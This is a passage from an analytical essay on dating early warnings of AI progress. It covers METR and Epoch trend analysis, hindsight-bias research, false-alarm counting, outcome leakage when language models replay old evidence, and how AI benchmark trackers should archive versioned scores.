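The new suite, TH1.1, didn't change the long-run doubling time but shortened the recent one by almost a fifth. Under a rule of "warn when the doubling time since 2024 falls below 100 days", TH1.1 would have triggered a public warning, while the old suite would not have for the same period. The warning would have come about 25 months after the faster trend began, compared with 15 months for the tentative note.

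METR chose the start of 2024 for convenience and did not estimate it as a break in the trend. Over such a short period, the doubling time depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch's copy of the TH1 values gives a doubling time of about 125 days for the record holders since January 2024 and 140 days for those since June 2024, both longer than METR's 109 days.

Uncertainty in the human task times used to calculate the horizons matters less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor changes when the trend crosses a threshold but doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR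 gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

### Epoch's expanding-window test

Epoch's April report tested how well each curve predicted later data, using an expanding-window test similar to the out-of-sample tests of the leading index. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, predicted the later values, then added one observation and repeated the process. The cutoffs start in June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR's horizons. Epoch mainly compared the errors on models released within six months after each cutoff.

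Epoch repeated the test on four versions of each series. One contains only record-setting models, another contains the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two turn the records into daily values. One of the daily versions draws a line between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Epoch also dropped observations to see whether the best performer changed. The split between reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures, but several smoothly accelerating curves came close.

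Like other out-of-sample tests, this isn't a real-time test. A true one would need:

- the index values that readers had at each cutoff, in place of the values in Epoch's current archive;
- only those curves that somebody had proposed by then;
- the labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" as people applied them at the time;
- a stated vintage for judging the forecasts, since the later scores change too.

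The winning curve does poorly on the second condition. In June 2024 there were no public reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted a separate line to them. Epoch's September page labels every model after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model "for simplicity". This is sensible for describing past models, but a forecaster in 2024 couldn't have used it.

The first condition can't be met for the 2024 break because there were no ECI values before October 2025. A real-time test of the ECI can only cover later changes. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic from October 2025 would be a candidate. However, according to Infobae, METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against it.

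### Could both series share a flaw?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both show an acceleration in 2024, but these findings aren't fully independent. Although the ECI didn't use METR's results at its launch, the two measures cover many of the same models and similar skills.

The two series also grew at similar rates. Epoch AI says that at launch, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR horizon. At that rate, the ECI's growth of 8.3 points a year before the break would mean one doubling every seven months, and its growth of 15.5 points a year after it, one every 118 days. These are close to METR's long-run and recent doubling times, respectively.

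The wrong scale can create a bend in a trend by itself. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals on its scale. The ECI's formula determines how much harder one benchmark is than another, and a different formula could stretch the top of the scale without changing the order of the models. A steady climb would then look like an acceleration. Such a change might alter the estimated date of a break in the trend, though it would not alter the dates on which models set records.

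Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion of this kind in METR's data. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

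This makes it less likely that the axis explains the acceleration Epoch found in METR's data. The best models passed through the easy stretch from March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, to October 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes on TH1. The axis should therefore have made growth look too fast before October 2024 and slower afterwards, but Epoch found that growth sped up from that month. The distortion is a bigger problem for doubling times calculated from January 2024 onwards, because that period includes the last part of the easy stretch.

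Naam raises a different worry in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that progress is much slower on the messier work inside companies. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Epoch concedes that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models on automatic feedback. The speed-up may be real but limited to those fields.

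Epoch's best evidence on this point is its fourth measure, an index built from results on the second version of WeirdML. A single straight line fitted the index best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent training has not focused on.

WeirdML can also be marked automatically, so automatic marking alone can't explain why the other series accelerate. What developers train for seems a better explanation. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and its first cutoff is January 2025, after the supposed break. With so little data on the old trend, the test could easily have missed an acceleration as large as the one in the ECI.

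## Hindsight bias in histories of AI progress

An analyst who has rebuilt every vintage correctly still reads them knowing what happened next. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a patient who sues her doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen the tumour clearly on a later X-ray, testifies that the first doctor should have spotted it on the earlier one. Nobody has altered the earlier X-ray, so it is a perfect vintage, but the second doctor knows where to look on it from having seen the later one.

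Anyone who searches the record for early warnings of an AI event already knows that the event happened. Hundreds of scores, reports and forum posts appeared in the months before it, and the analyst picks the ones that point to the event and reads the ambiguous ones the same way. Writing down in advance what will count as a warning limits this bias, but most people only start looking for warnings after the event.

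Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning that an event occurred, that it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. Roese and Vohs stress that using later knowledge isn't always a mistake. A doctor treating a patient today should use a later X-ray over an earlier one, and current data are the right guide to which AI indicator to watch next year. But it is a mistake to use later X-rays or data to judge what somebody could have seen in the past.

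### Reading the same evidence with and without the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage and estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the sentences were false.

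| Outcome | Average probability, no outcome given | Average probability, told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The passage seemed to lead up to whichever ending the students had read. Fischhoff found the same pattern with other groups of students and with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 points on average.

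The students also rated the relevance of each statement in the passage from one to seven. One statement was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who didn't know the outcome gave it 4.3, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. This result matters most for histories of AI progress because it shows that beliefs about the outcome can change which signals seem relevant.

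Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The gap shrank from 10.8 points to 9.2, which could be chance. Another 94 students guessed what people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and they were off by 8.7 points. So promising to forget the outcome, or trying to imagine what a reader in 2023 would have thought, helps an analyst very little.

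### Misremembered forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested whether people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some time after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall or reconstruct their estimates, and then to say which outcomes had happened.

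After two weeks, 67 percent of the students mostly remembered probabilities that were too high for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 percent did, although the difference is only borderline significant. The bias was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened, for which only 57 percent of students mostly remembered probabilities that were too low.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical remembered probability *r* for each original probability *p*, both in percent:

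$$r = 54 + 0.37\,p \quad \text{(believed to have happened)}$$

$$r = 7 + 0.63\,p \quad \text{(believed not to have happened)}$$

A student who had given an event a 20 percent chance would typically remember giving it about 61 percent if it seemed to have happened, and about 20 percent if it didn't.

Hindsight bias makes the past look less surprising than it was. The students believed that a tenth of the outcomes they had called impossible did happen, yet they remembered giving at least a 30 percent chance to almost everything they thought had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance but remembers giving it 50 may decide to prepare better for events with a 50 percent chance, and will then be unprepared when the next 30 percent event happens.

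Making a forecast did little to protect students from the bias, so a written forecast helps only if someone looks it up. Another 64 students had made no forecasts and had to say what they would have predicted. Among them, 69 percent mostly gave probabilities that were too high for events they thought had happened, compared with 74 percent of those who had made forecasts.

### Three forms of the bias

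Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three forms. People misremember what they predicted, come to see the outcome as inevitable, or believe they could have foreseen it. The table gives an invented example of each for AI.

| Form | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | A researcher recalls having expected AI to pass a certain exam by 2024 | The forecast the researcher made at the time |
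| Inevitability | A history presents the exam result as the only thing that larger training runs could have led to | Periods with the same growth in training and no such result |
| Foreseeability | A commentator claims that anyone who followed the benchmark would have known | The readable date, and how often the benchmark gave false alarms |

Vintages help most with the last form, and even there they establish only which numbers a reader had.

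According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is stronger when people can explain an outcome with a neat chain of causes, and even a surprising event can then come to look inevitable. They also suspect that new tools for visualising data may strengthen the bias. Charts of AI progress plausibly do this, because a smooth curve through a dozen models doesn't show the other directions the curve could have taken.

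Motives also affect what people say they foresaw. Roese and Vohs report that people who controlled a situation that went badly tend to claim they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to claim they knew. The evidence comes from areas such as workplace setbacks, elections and sport. If the pattern holds for AI incidents, developers will understate how much warning they had and outside critics will overstate it, so neither side's recollection will be a good substitute for dated logs.

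### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 and found a standardised difference of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. A standardised difference, *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. With groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to it as follows:

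$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.17}{\sqrt{1-0.17^2}} \approx 0.35$$

The two results are close, although Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call theirs small and suggest that people may worry too much about the bias. If judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than 65 percent of those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimate that at most 7 to 27 percent of people would make a different decision because of the bias, depending on the task and on what they learn about the outcome.

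Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found a difference of 0.60 among 890 participants when people had to ignore the outcome. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure also added questions about depressive symptoms, so the two may not be fully independent. Chen and colleagues also replicated a related experiment from 1977, in which people learned the results of scientific studies, and found a difference of 0.40 among 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology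 of experimental surprises*.

The bias is probably real but smaller than the Gurkha figures suggest, and it may not appear in every setting. For lead times, though, the problem may be worse than the laboratory results suggest. Fischhoff's students all read the same dozen statements, but someone writing a history of AI chooses from thousands of documents, so a slight preference for signals that fit the outcome can distort the selection more.

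### Pearl Harbor and the false-alarm count

Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in December 1941. The signs of the attack were "buried in noise", as Fischhoff's introduction to *Hindsight bias* summarises her account, but people afterwards blamed the naval commander, Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing them. Fischhoff's 1975 paper quotes her: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, it has several possible meanings, and nobody can yet tell which of the surrounding messages are irrelevant.

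We can turn her argument into a test by counting how often the same signal appeared and nothing happened. Suppose an indicator either gives a warning or stays silent each quarter for ten years. Four events occur in different quarters, each with a warning in the quarter before. In a history that starts from the events, the indicator would have a perfect record, because that history leaves out the warnings that no event followed.

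| | Event in the next quarter | No event in the next quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| No warning | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Only 4 of the 16 warnings were right. A reader who saw a warning should have put the chance of an event at 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for an average quarter. The usual measure of how much a signal is worth is the likelihood ratio:

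$$\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{event})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{no event})} = \frac{4/4}{12/36} = 3$$

The warning triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which is useful but far from the certainty a reader might infer from four hits out of four.

The 24 quiet quarters in the bottom row matter as much as the false alarms. Without them, the record would contain only the 16 quarters with a warning. The indicator would still have preceded all four events and given 12 false alarms, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it would carry no information.

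The count also shows how easily a perfect record can arise by luck. If an unrelated indicator gives 16 warnings at random over the 40 quarters, the chance that it covers all four events is

$$\frac{16\times15\times14\times13}{40\times39\times38\times37} \approx 2\%$$

If a useless indicator has about a 2 percent chance of a perfect record, an analyst who looks through 50 of them, each independent of the others, has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Allowing more time between warning and event also makes a perfect record more likely by chance. If each quarter has a 40 percent chance of a warning, and a warning counts when it comes within a year before the event, each event has an 87 percent chance of having one. For four events more than a year apart, a single useless indicator then has a 57 percent chance of a perfect record.

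AI scores mostly rise and many events happen only once, so the analyst has to count an indicator's false alarms across comparable cases. For example, the analyst can apply the rule "AI will do a job unsupervised within a year of scoring 50 percent on a benchmark for that job" to every occupation that has such a benchmark, and count those where the score reached 50 percent and a year passed without the event. Each occupation needs its own dated event, or the analyst could decide case by case what counts as unsupervised.

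Other signals, such as worried posts by employees of AI companies, don't have a threshold. For these, the analyst can compare the month before each event with a matched month in which nothing similar happened. Nine worried posts before an incident are not a clear warning if the matched month had eight. The two months should be close together because the amount of writing about AI has grown over time. Ideally, the person who decides which posts count as worried doesn't know which month preceded the incident.

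### What reduces the bias

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce it. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. According to Roese and Vohs, a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a 2004 meta-analysis that defined expertise more strictly found no relation.

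The best-supported mental exercise for reducing hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct before estimating the probabilities. Roese and Vohs report that the bias was smaller, though still present, among those who first had to give a reason each diagnosis might be true.

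In several experiments, people who had to think of ten ways another outcome could have happened showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of two. They found it difficult to think of ten and apparently took this as a sign that the other outcomes were implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three alternatives. The alternatives also shouldn't all depend on one obvious cause. An athlete who thinks "I would have won if I had trained harder" has explained the loss, which makes it seem more predictable.

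An analyst might ask what could have stopped the accountancy firm from ever filing an unchecked tax return, even though the AI system had scored 50 percent. The firm's insurer might have refused to cover mistakes, or the system might have failed on the forms that the benchmark left out. If both were plausible when the score came out, the score was weaker evidence than it looks now.

In a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. The meta-analysis may have combined effective methods with useless ones, but its result doesn't support relying on mental exercises alone.

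Readers who don't know the outcome avoid the problem, because they have nothing to forget. Fischhoff's group that wasn't told the outcome was in this position. An analyst could give such readers a vintage and ask how likely they think the event is. They are hard to find, because most people who can interpret an AI benchmark already know what happened in AI. Fischhoff chose events familiar enough for students to judge sensibly but obscure enough that they wouldn't know the ending. Less famous AI events would therefore work better, such as whether a particular small developer released a model by its announced date. People from other fields are less likely to know the outcome, but they may also miss signals that a specialist would have understood at the time.

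### Forecasts as records of belief

A dated forecast avoids hindsight bias because the forecaster couldn't have known the outcome. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, keeps each question's wording and forecast history. Its question about GPT-4's training compute opened in 2022, before the model came out, so the early answers record what people expected when no estimate existed. The Forecasting Research Institute collects dated forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests.

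Such records are the best protection against misremembered forecasts, but they can't establish everything an analyst may want to know:

- They show what the participants believed, which may differ from what the available data justified. If forecasters gave an event 5 percent, the evidence may have been weak, or they may have overlooked it.
- A probability alone doesn't show which indicator changed somebody's mind, so a rise in the forecast after a benchmark result isn't proof that the result caused it.
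- The group's median can move because different people answered, even if nobody changed their view.
- Records exist only for questions that somebody thought to ask. The events that nobody imagined are missing, and those were the biggest surprises.

Forecasts can also become public long after people made them, as did the answers to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. They are good evidence of what the respondents believed then, but not of what outside readers could have known.

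An analyst can reintroduce hindsight bias by searching old forecasts for one that came true. Among a thousand forecasters, someone will have named roughly the right date for almost any event. The fair comparison uses the forecasts of everyone who answered the question, or those of a person chosen for their record on earlier questions.

### Grading a forecast against a vintage

The data used to grade a forecast can also be revised. Suppose somebody predicted in April 2025 that METR's highest time horizon would reach three hours by the end of August. In August, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes, so the prediction was wrong by that estimate. In January 2026, METR revised the estimate to 214 minutes, which would make the prediction correct. The August estimate is better for grading the forecaster, who could only have had METR's original tasks in mind, while the January estimate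 is better for judging whether models had become that capable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo later assessed its predictions for 2025. A self-assessment like this is fairly safe from misremembering because the text is public and fixed, but the grader still faces the same choice of which version of each score to use.

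One of its predictions was that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. The best published score that August was 74.9 percent, ten points lower. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 makes the miss harder to interpret. If 82 of the 500 tasks were broken and could be passed only from memory, the best model solved 90 percent of the other 418 if it passed none of the broken ones, and 82 percent if it passed 31 of them, as many as GPT-5.2 did.

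| How to grade the prediction of 85% | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, August 2025 | 75% | Missed by 10 points |
| Sound tasks only, no broken tasks passed | 90% | Met |
| Sound tasks only, 31 broken tasks passed | 82% | Missed by 3 points |

The prediction was about the score, so the first row is the right grade for it as written. The other two rows are relevant to whether the scenario overestimated how well AI could program. A grader who has seen the results can justify using the second row if they want the scenario to have been right, or stop at the first if they don't. The grader should therefore choose the vintage before calculating the results.

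### Language models as readers of old evidence

A current language model asked to replay the past has usually been trained on text that includes the outcome. Telling it that today is 1 May 2023 and that it may use only what people knew then is much like the instruction Fischhoff gave his 80 students, and it removes nothing from the model's parameters. Language models otherwise seem well suited to the task, because they can read thousands of old documents, apply one rule to all of them and then repeat the exercise with a different rule.

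Developers' stated training cutoffs don't fully solve this. A cutoff marks roughly when the main training text ends, but later training on selected examples can add newer information. Documents from before the cutoff may also discuss the outcome of an earlier event, so the cutoff has to come before the event itself.

Search results can leak the outcome to a model whose training text doesn't contain it. A date filter may go by the day a page first appeared and so let through later edits. The "last updated" line on Matuschak's notes on GPT-4 may also miss later edits. The order of the results can leak the outcome too. If a search engine favours pages that many others link to, an obscure post that later proved right may come first because of links it gained afterwards, although hardly anyone saw it at the time.

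The analyst's question can also reveal the outcome. Asking how likely it was in early 2023 that a model's training compute would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP suggests that this threshold turned out to be important. Mixing in questions about thresholds that no model crossed would make the outcome harder to guess.

One way to measure leakage is to ask a model about similar events from before and after its training cutoff, giving it only documents from before each event. Suppose it assigns an average probability of 80 percent to events that happened before the cutoff and 55 percent to events that happened after it. The 25-point gap suggests leakage, although the later events may have been harder to predict. The test also needs to include events that didn't happen, because otherwise a model that gives everything a high probability would look accurate.

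A second test follows Fischhoff's design more closely. The analyst gives the model the same old documents several times, each time with a different outcome presented as true, and asks it to ignore the outcome. If its estimates shift with the stated outcome, it is unlikely to set aside what it learned in training. As another check, the analyst can replace the names of models and companies with invented ones, though this removes information that a reader at the time would have used.

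Leakage can also show up as an unusually low false-alarm count. In the ten-year example, a model with access to the outcome might give warnings before all four events and none in the other 36 quarters. Someone reading the same evidence without that access would probably have given some of the twelve false alarms. A replay with no false alarms therefore needs a leakage check before anyone credits the indicator.

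The safest choice is a model with parameters saved before the event and no access to search, so that the outcome can't influence its answers. Such models aren't always available. Developers withdraw old ones, as happened with the original GPT-3, and companies may update an online model without changing its name. Downloadable models are better because anyone can keep a copy and prove with a checksum that it hasn't changed.

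The alternative is to train a new model only on text up to a chosen date. How well this works depends on dating millions of documents correctly, since a few pages edited later can be enough to reveal a famous outcome. The training that later teaches the model to follow instructions must also use old material or examples that don't reveal what happened after the cutoff. An earlier cutoff leaves less text to learn from, which tends to make the model worse at interpreting what it is given. Each model also covers only one cutoff date, but finding the date when an indicator became readable requires asking the same question month by month.

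A human expert might have noticed a warning that a weak model misses. Before using such a model, the analyst should check that it can understand the material by testing it on events before its cutoff, using documents that report what happened. Even a model that passes may judge the evidence differently from people. Comparing its estimates with human forecasts from the same date would show whether they resemble those of any of the people whose lead time the analyst is trying to measure.

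## What a tracker of AI progress should archive

Every replay depends on what publishers kept at the time. The Philadelphia Fed put its archive of old economic data online in 1999, and the St. Louis Fed has run a similar archive, ALFRED, since 2006. An AI tracker could copy either design.

### Two working designs

ALFRED adds a new dated record only when a value changes. These two records are for US output growth in the second quarter of 2010, the example used in slides from FRED.

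| Period described | Value | Current from | Current until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2010 | 2.4% | 30 July 2010 | 26 August 2010 |
| Second quarter 2010 | 1.6% | 27 August 2010 | the next revision |

In the St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods*, a record's period includes both its start and end dates, so a new record has to start the day after the old one ends. A value that is still current has the end date 9999-12-31. The names of series and sources also have start and end dates, because agencies sometimes change them. pyfredapi's *FRED Series*, the manual for a program that reads these records, lists three requests that any archive should be able to handle: all versions of a series, its first releases only, and the series as of a given date.

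The Philadelphia Fed instead saves each vintage whole, including the values that hadn't changed. Its *Data Files* also describes a shorter file for selected variables, with the first, second, third and latest published values for each period.

The shorter file is useful for measuring typical revisions but can't date every signal. Based on the figures in The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021), its entries for the change in US employment in January 2008 would begin with losses of 17,000 and 22,000 jobs and end with a gain of 11,000. They wouldn't show that the estimate changed from a loss to a gain in February 2011.

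Complete vintages are easier for an AI tracker to save because its tables are small. Saving the horizons of 33 models every week for a year means storing 1,716 numbers. A program can later convert the vintages to ALFRED's format by comparing each one with the next.

ALFRED's list of vintage dates leaves out releases that changed nothing, as Microsoft's *Federal Reserve Economic Data (Independent Publisher) (Preview)* points out. This does little harm with monthly statistics, but an unchanged AI score could mean that the tracker's staff checked it last week or forgot about it a year ago. An AI tracker should therefore also log the date of each check.

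An archive can contain its own mistakes. The Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* records that on 10 October 2008 the bank changed the corporate profits figure for the second quarter of 1980, in its vintage from early 1981, from 117.1 to 146.5. A rule of "warn when profits fall below 120" would have produced a warning when tested on the archive before that day but not after, although what people saw in 1981 hadn't changed. ALFRED's fifth entry, the day staff typed in the value, lets users tell such corrections from real revisions. The Philadelphia Fed also deleted some figures that the source had probably revised, because it didn't have the revision report, and leaving a gap was better than guessing.

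### One AI score in ALFRED's format

NCRI, a public index that ranks 278 language models, revised its scores twice in its first three days. Its *Changelog* (2026) gives enough detail to write the records for GPT-4.

| Model | Reference date | Value | Version | Current from | Current until | Backcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 106.58 | c14.5 | 7 September 2026 | 7 September 2026 | Yes |
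| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 100.06 | 15.0 | 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 73.69 | 15.2 | 9 September 2026 | open | Yes |

On 8 September NCRI changed only its units. The estimate of GPT-4's ability stayed the same, but ten points now stood for a doubling of the odds of solving a task. On 9 September NCRI added 12 groups of harder tasks, dropped two items and fitted everything again. It also moved the score that corresponds to an average group of the original tasks from 130 to 100. That shift alone took 30 points off GPT-4, and the new fit put 3.6 back. (The changelog warns that no formula converts the older scores into the new ones.)

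GPT-4 meets the rule "warn when a model scores 100" in the first two versions but not in the third, although its rank only moved from 83rd to 82nd. Without the version column, this would look like a large reassessment of GPT-4. A tracker should therefore record the date of a score's units as well as the date of the score.

### What to keep besides the numbers

Each item in the table is necessary for answering a particular question about lead time.

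| What to keep | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the task set, with an identifier for each task | Whether a crossing came from a better model or from different tasks |
| Scoring code and answer key | Whether the same answers would have given a warning under the old marking |
| Test software and settings | Whether a crossing came from the model or from, say, a higher token limit |
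| Exact model identifier | Which release date the crossing belongs to |
| Raw runs: each attempt, with its answer and result | When a different rule, such as one based on the 80% horizon, would have given a warning |
| Confidence interval as published | When a rule based on the lower bound first gave a warning |
| Date of the run | When the evaluator could have had the warning |
| Date of publication | When the public could have had it |
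| Mark on every backcast | Whether anyone had the indicator before the event |

Most published scores come with very little of this information. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and converted them to one format. In 98 percent of the rows, the source didn't include the name of the service that had run the model. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was included in 23 percent of rows, averaged over the 31 kinds of source. Of the nine fields the paper reports, only the model's name was never missing.

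A model's name can be too vague to identify the version tested. In METR's original data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and the November 2023 version had one of 8.5 minutes. A tracker that recorded both as "GPT-4" and warned at a horizon of eight minutes could date the crossing of that threshold almost eight months too early.

Test software can matter more than the choice of model. Batzner and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another. Some of these differences are only chance, and a tracker needs the raw runs to tell which. When METR switched programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR had the results for each task, so it could compare the two programs task by task, and it found a significant difference for only two of five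 models, neither of them Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Raw answers also show failures that a score doesn't. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 tests on three models and compared their results with the official ones. On one test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the repeat produced actual answers and a low score above zero. A tracker that had kept only the zero would have recorded a fault in the service as a lack of ability. On another test, the official run and the repeat used the same method to pick questions but had none in common, because the software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows. A tracker should therefore save the list of tasks it used, not just the name of the task set.

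The archived settings should include the hardware if the test has a time limit. FrontierMath gives a model's program 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A program that runs out of time on that machine might finish on a faster one in 2028.

### Could a stranger recover last year's series?

The table grades four publishers on this question. Two of the series started in 2026, so for them it asks about their earliest scores.

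| Series | Recoverable? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | Mostly | Values on a particular day |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Mostly | Answers to private problems |
| Epoch AI, ECI and training compute | Only in fragments | Publisher overwrites old values |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 | Launch scores | Private games, so no outside recalculation |
| NCRI | Yes, except perhaps one version | Version 15.1 |

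METR archives its data better than most trackers do. Its page offers the original horizons for models up to November 2025 next to the current ones, with links to the analysis code and the raw data, so an outsider can recover the final state of the old series without help. Recovering the series as it stood on a given day is harder because METR's update log has gaps. The *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a dashboard built on METR's data, also warns that METR's headline values can include new models before the file of individual runs does.

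Epoch's archiving practice varies by series. For FrontierMath, it kept the v1 page when it released v2, and the changelog lists how many problems were corrected and removed. Its benchmark database stores the prompt, answer and score for every question, as Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains, and a permissive licence lets anyone make copies. In February 2025, Epoch's internal records linked each run to the exact version of the code, but the public copies of the code could differ slightly. Epoch planned to release the exact versions soon.

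Outsiders who need earlier versions of the ECI and the training compute estimates have to rely on tables in old articles and on other people's copies. Epoch could solve most of this problem by publishing its monthly backups, which wouldn't require collecting any new data.

ARC Prize recorded when it changed its scoring rule and revised its paper, so the two versions of the paper show the launch scores under both rules. Converting any other score requires the number of actions the model took on each level. If ARC Prize keeps those counts, it can apply any future rule to old runs, even for models that are no longer available.

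NCRI is a small project, yet it has the most thorough records of the four. It publishes its test items, including the two it dropped, and keeps the old scores in the same file as the new ones. It labels the code as it stood before each change and gives a short identifier for the set of items used. But its changelog mentions a version 15.1 that has no entry, so a fourth record for GPT-4 may be missing between 8 and 9 September.

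### Models and leaderboards that disappeared

A tracker can't prevent every loss of data. METR left 19 models out of TH1.1, so nobody knows how they would have done on the new tasks. Some were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models to change the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that gives models their tools.

METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew both models. It used its old software because its new software wasn't in place yet. Other trackers could also run models on new tasks whenever a developer announces a withdrawal date. Saved answers can partly replace access to a model, since a tracker can mark them again with a corrected key, but they don't show how the model would do on a new task.

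Whole leaderboards can vanish too. Papers with Code listed the best published results on thousands of AI benchmarks. Meta bought it in 2019 and closed it without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026) by Codesota, a site that now competes for its users. The closure took 9,327 leaderboards offline. Users of the forum CSPaper noticed on 26 July that the address redirected to GitHub, while Codesota says it redirects to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face. The redirect may have changed between the two reports.

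The data survived better than the site. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) confirms that the last export is still on GitHub, and volunteers put another copy on Hugging Face. They could do this legally because the site's licence, which Coursera's *Papers With Code* gives as CC-BY-SA, allowed copying. By May 2026, a new version of the site was running at a different address, according to Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026).

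But the last export is a single vintage, containing the leaderboards as they stood at the end. A result from 2021 may have been added that year or years later, so an analyst who wants to know what the site's visitors saw in 2022 needs an export from 2022.

Web archives fill such gaps less well for interactive charts than for ordinary pages. A text copy of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)* has the chart's captions and the words "Raw data available here", but none of the time horizon values. A publisher can avoid this loss by printing the values in a plain table under the chart.

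### Objections

#### It costs too much

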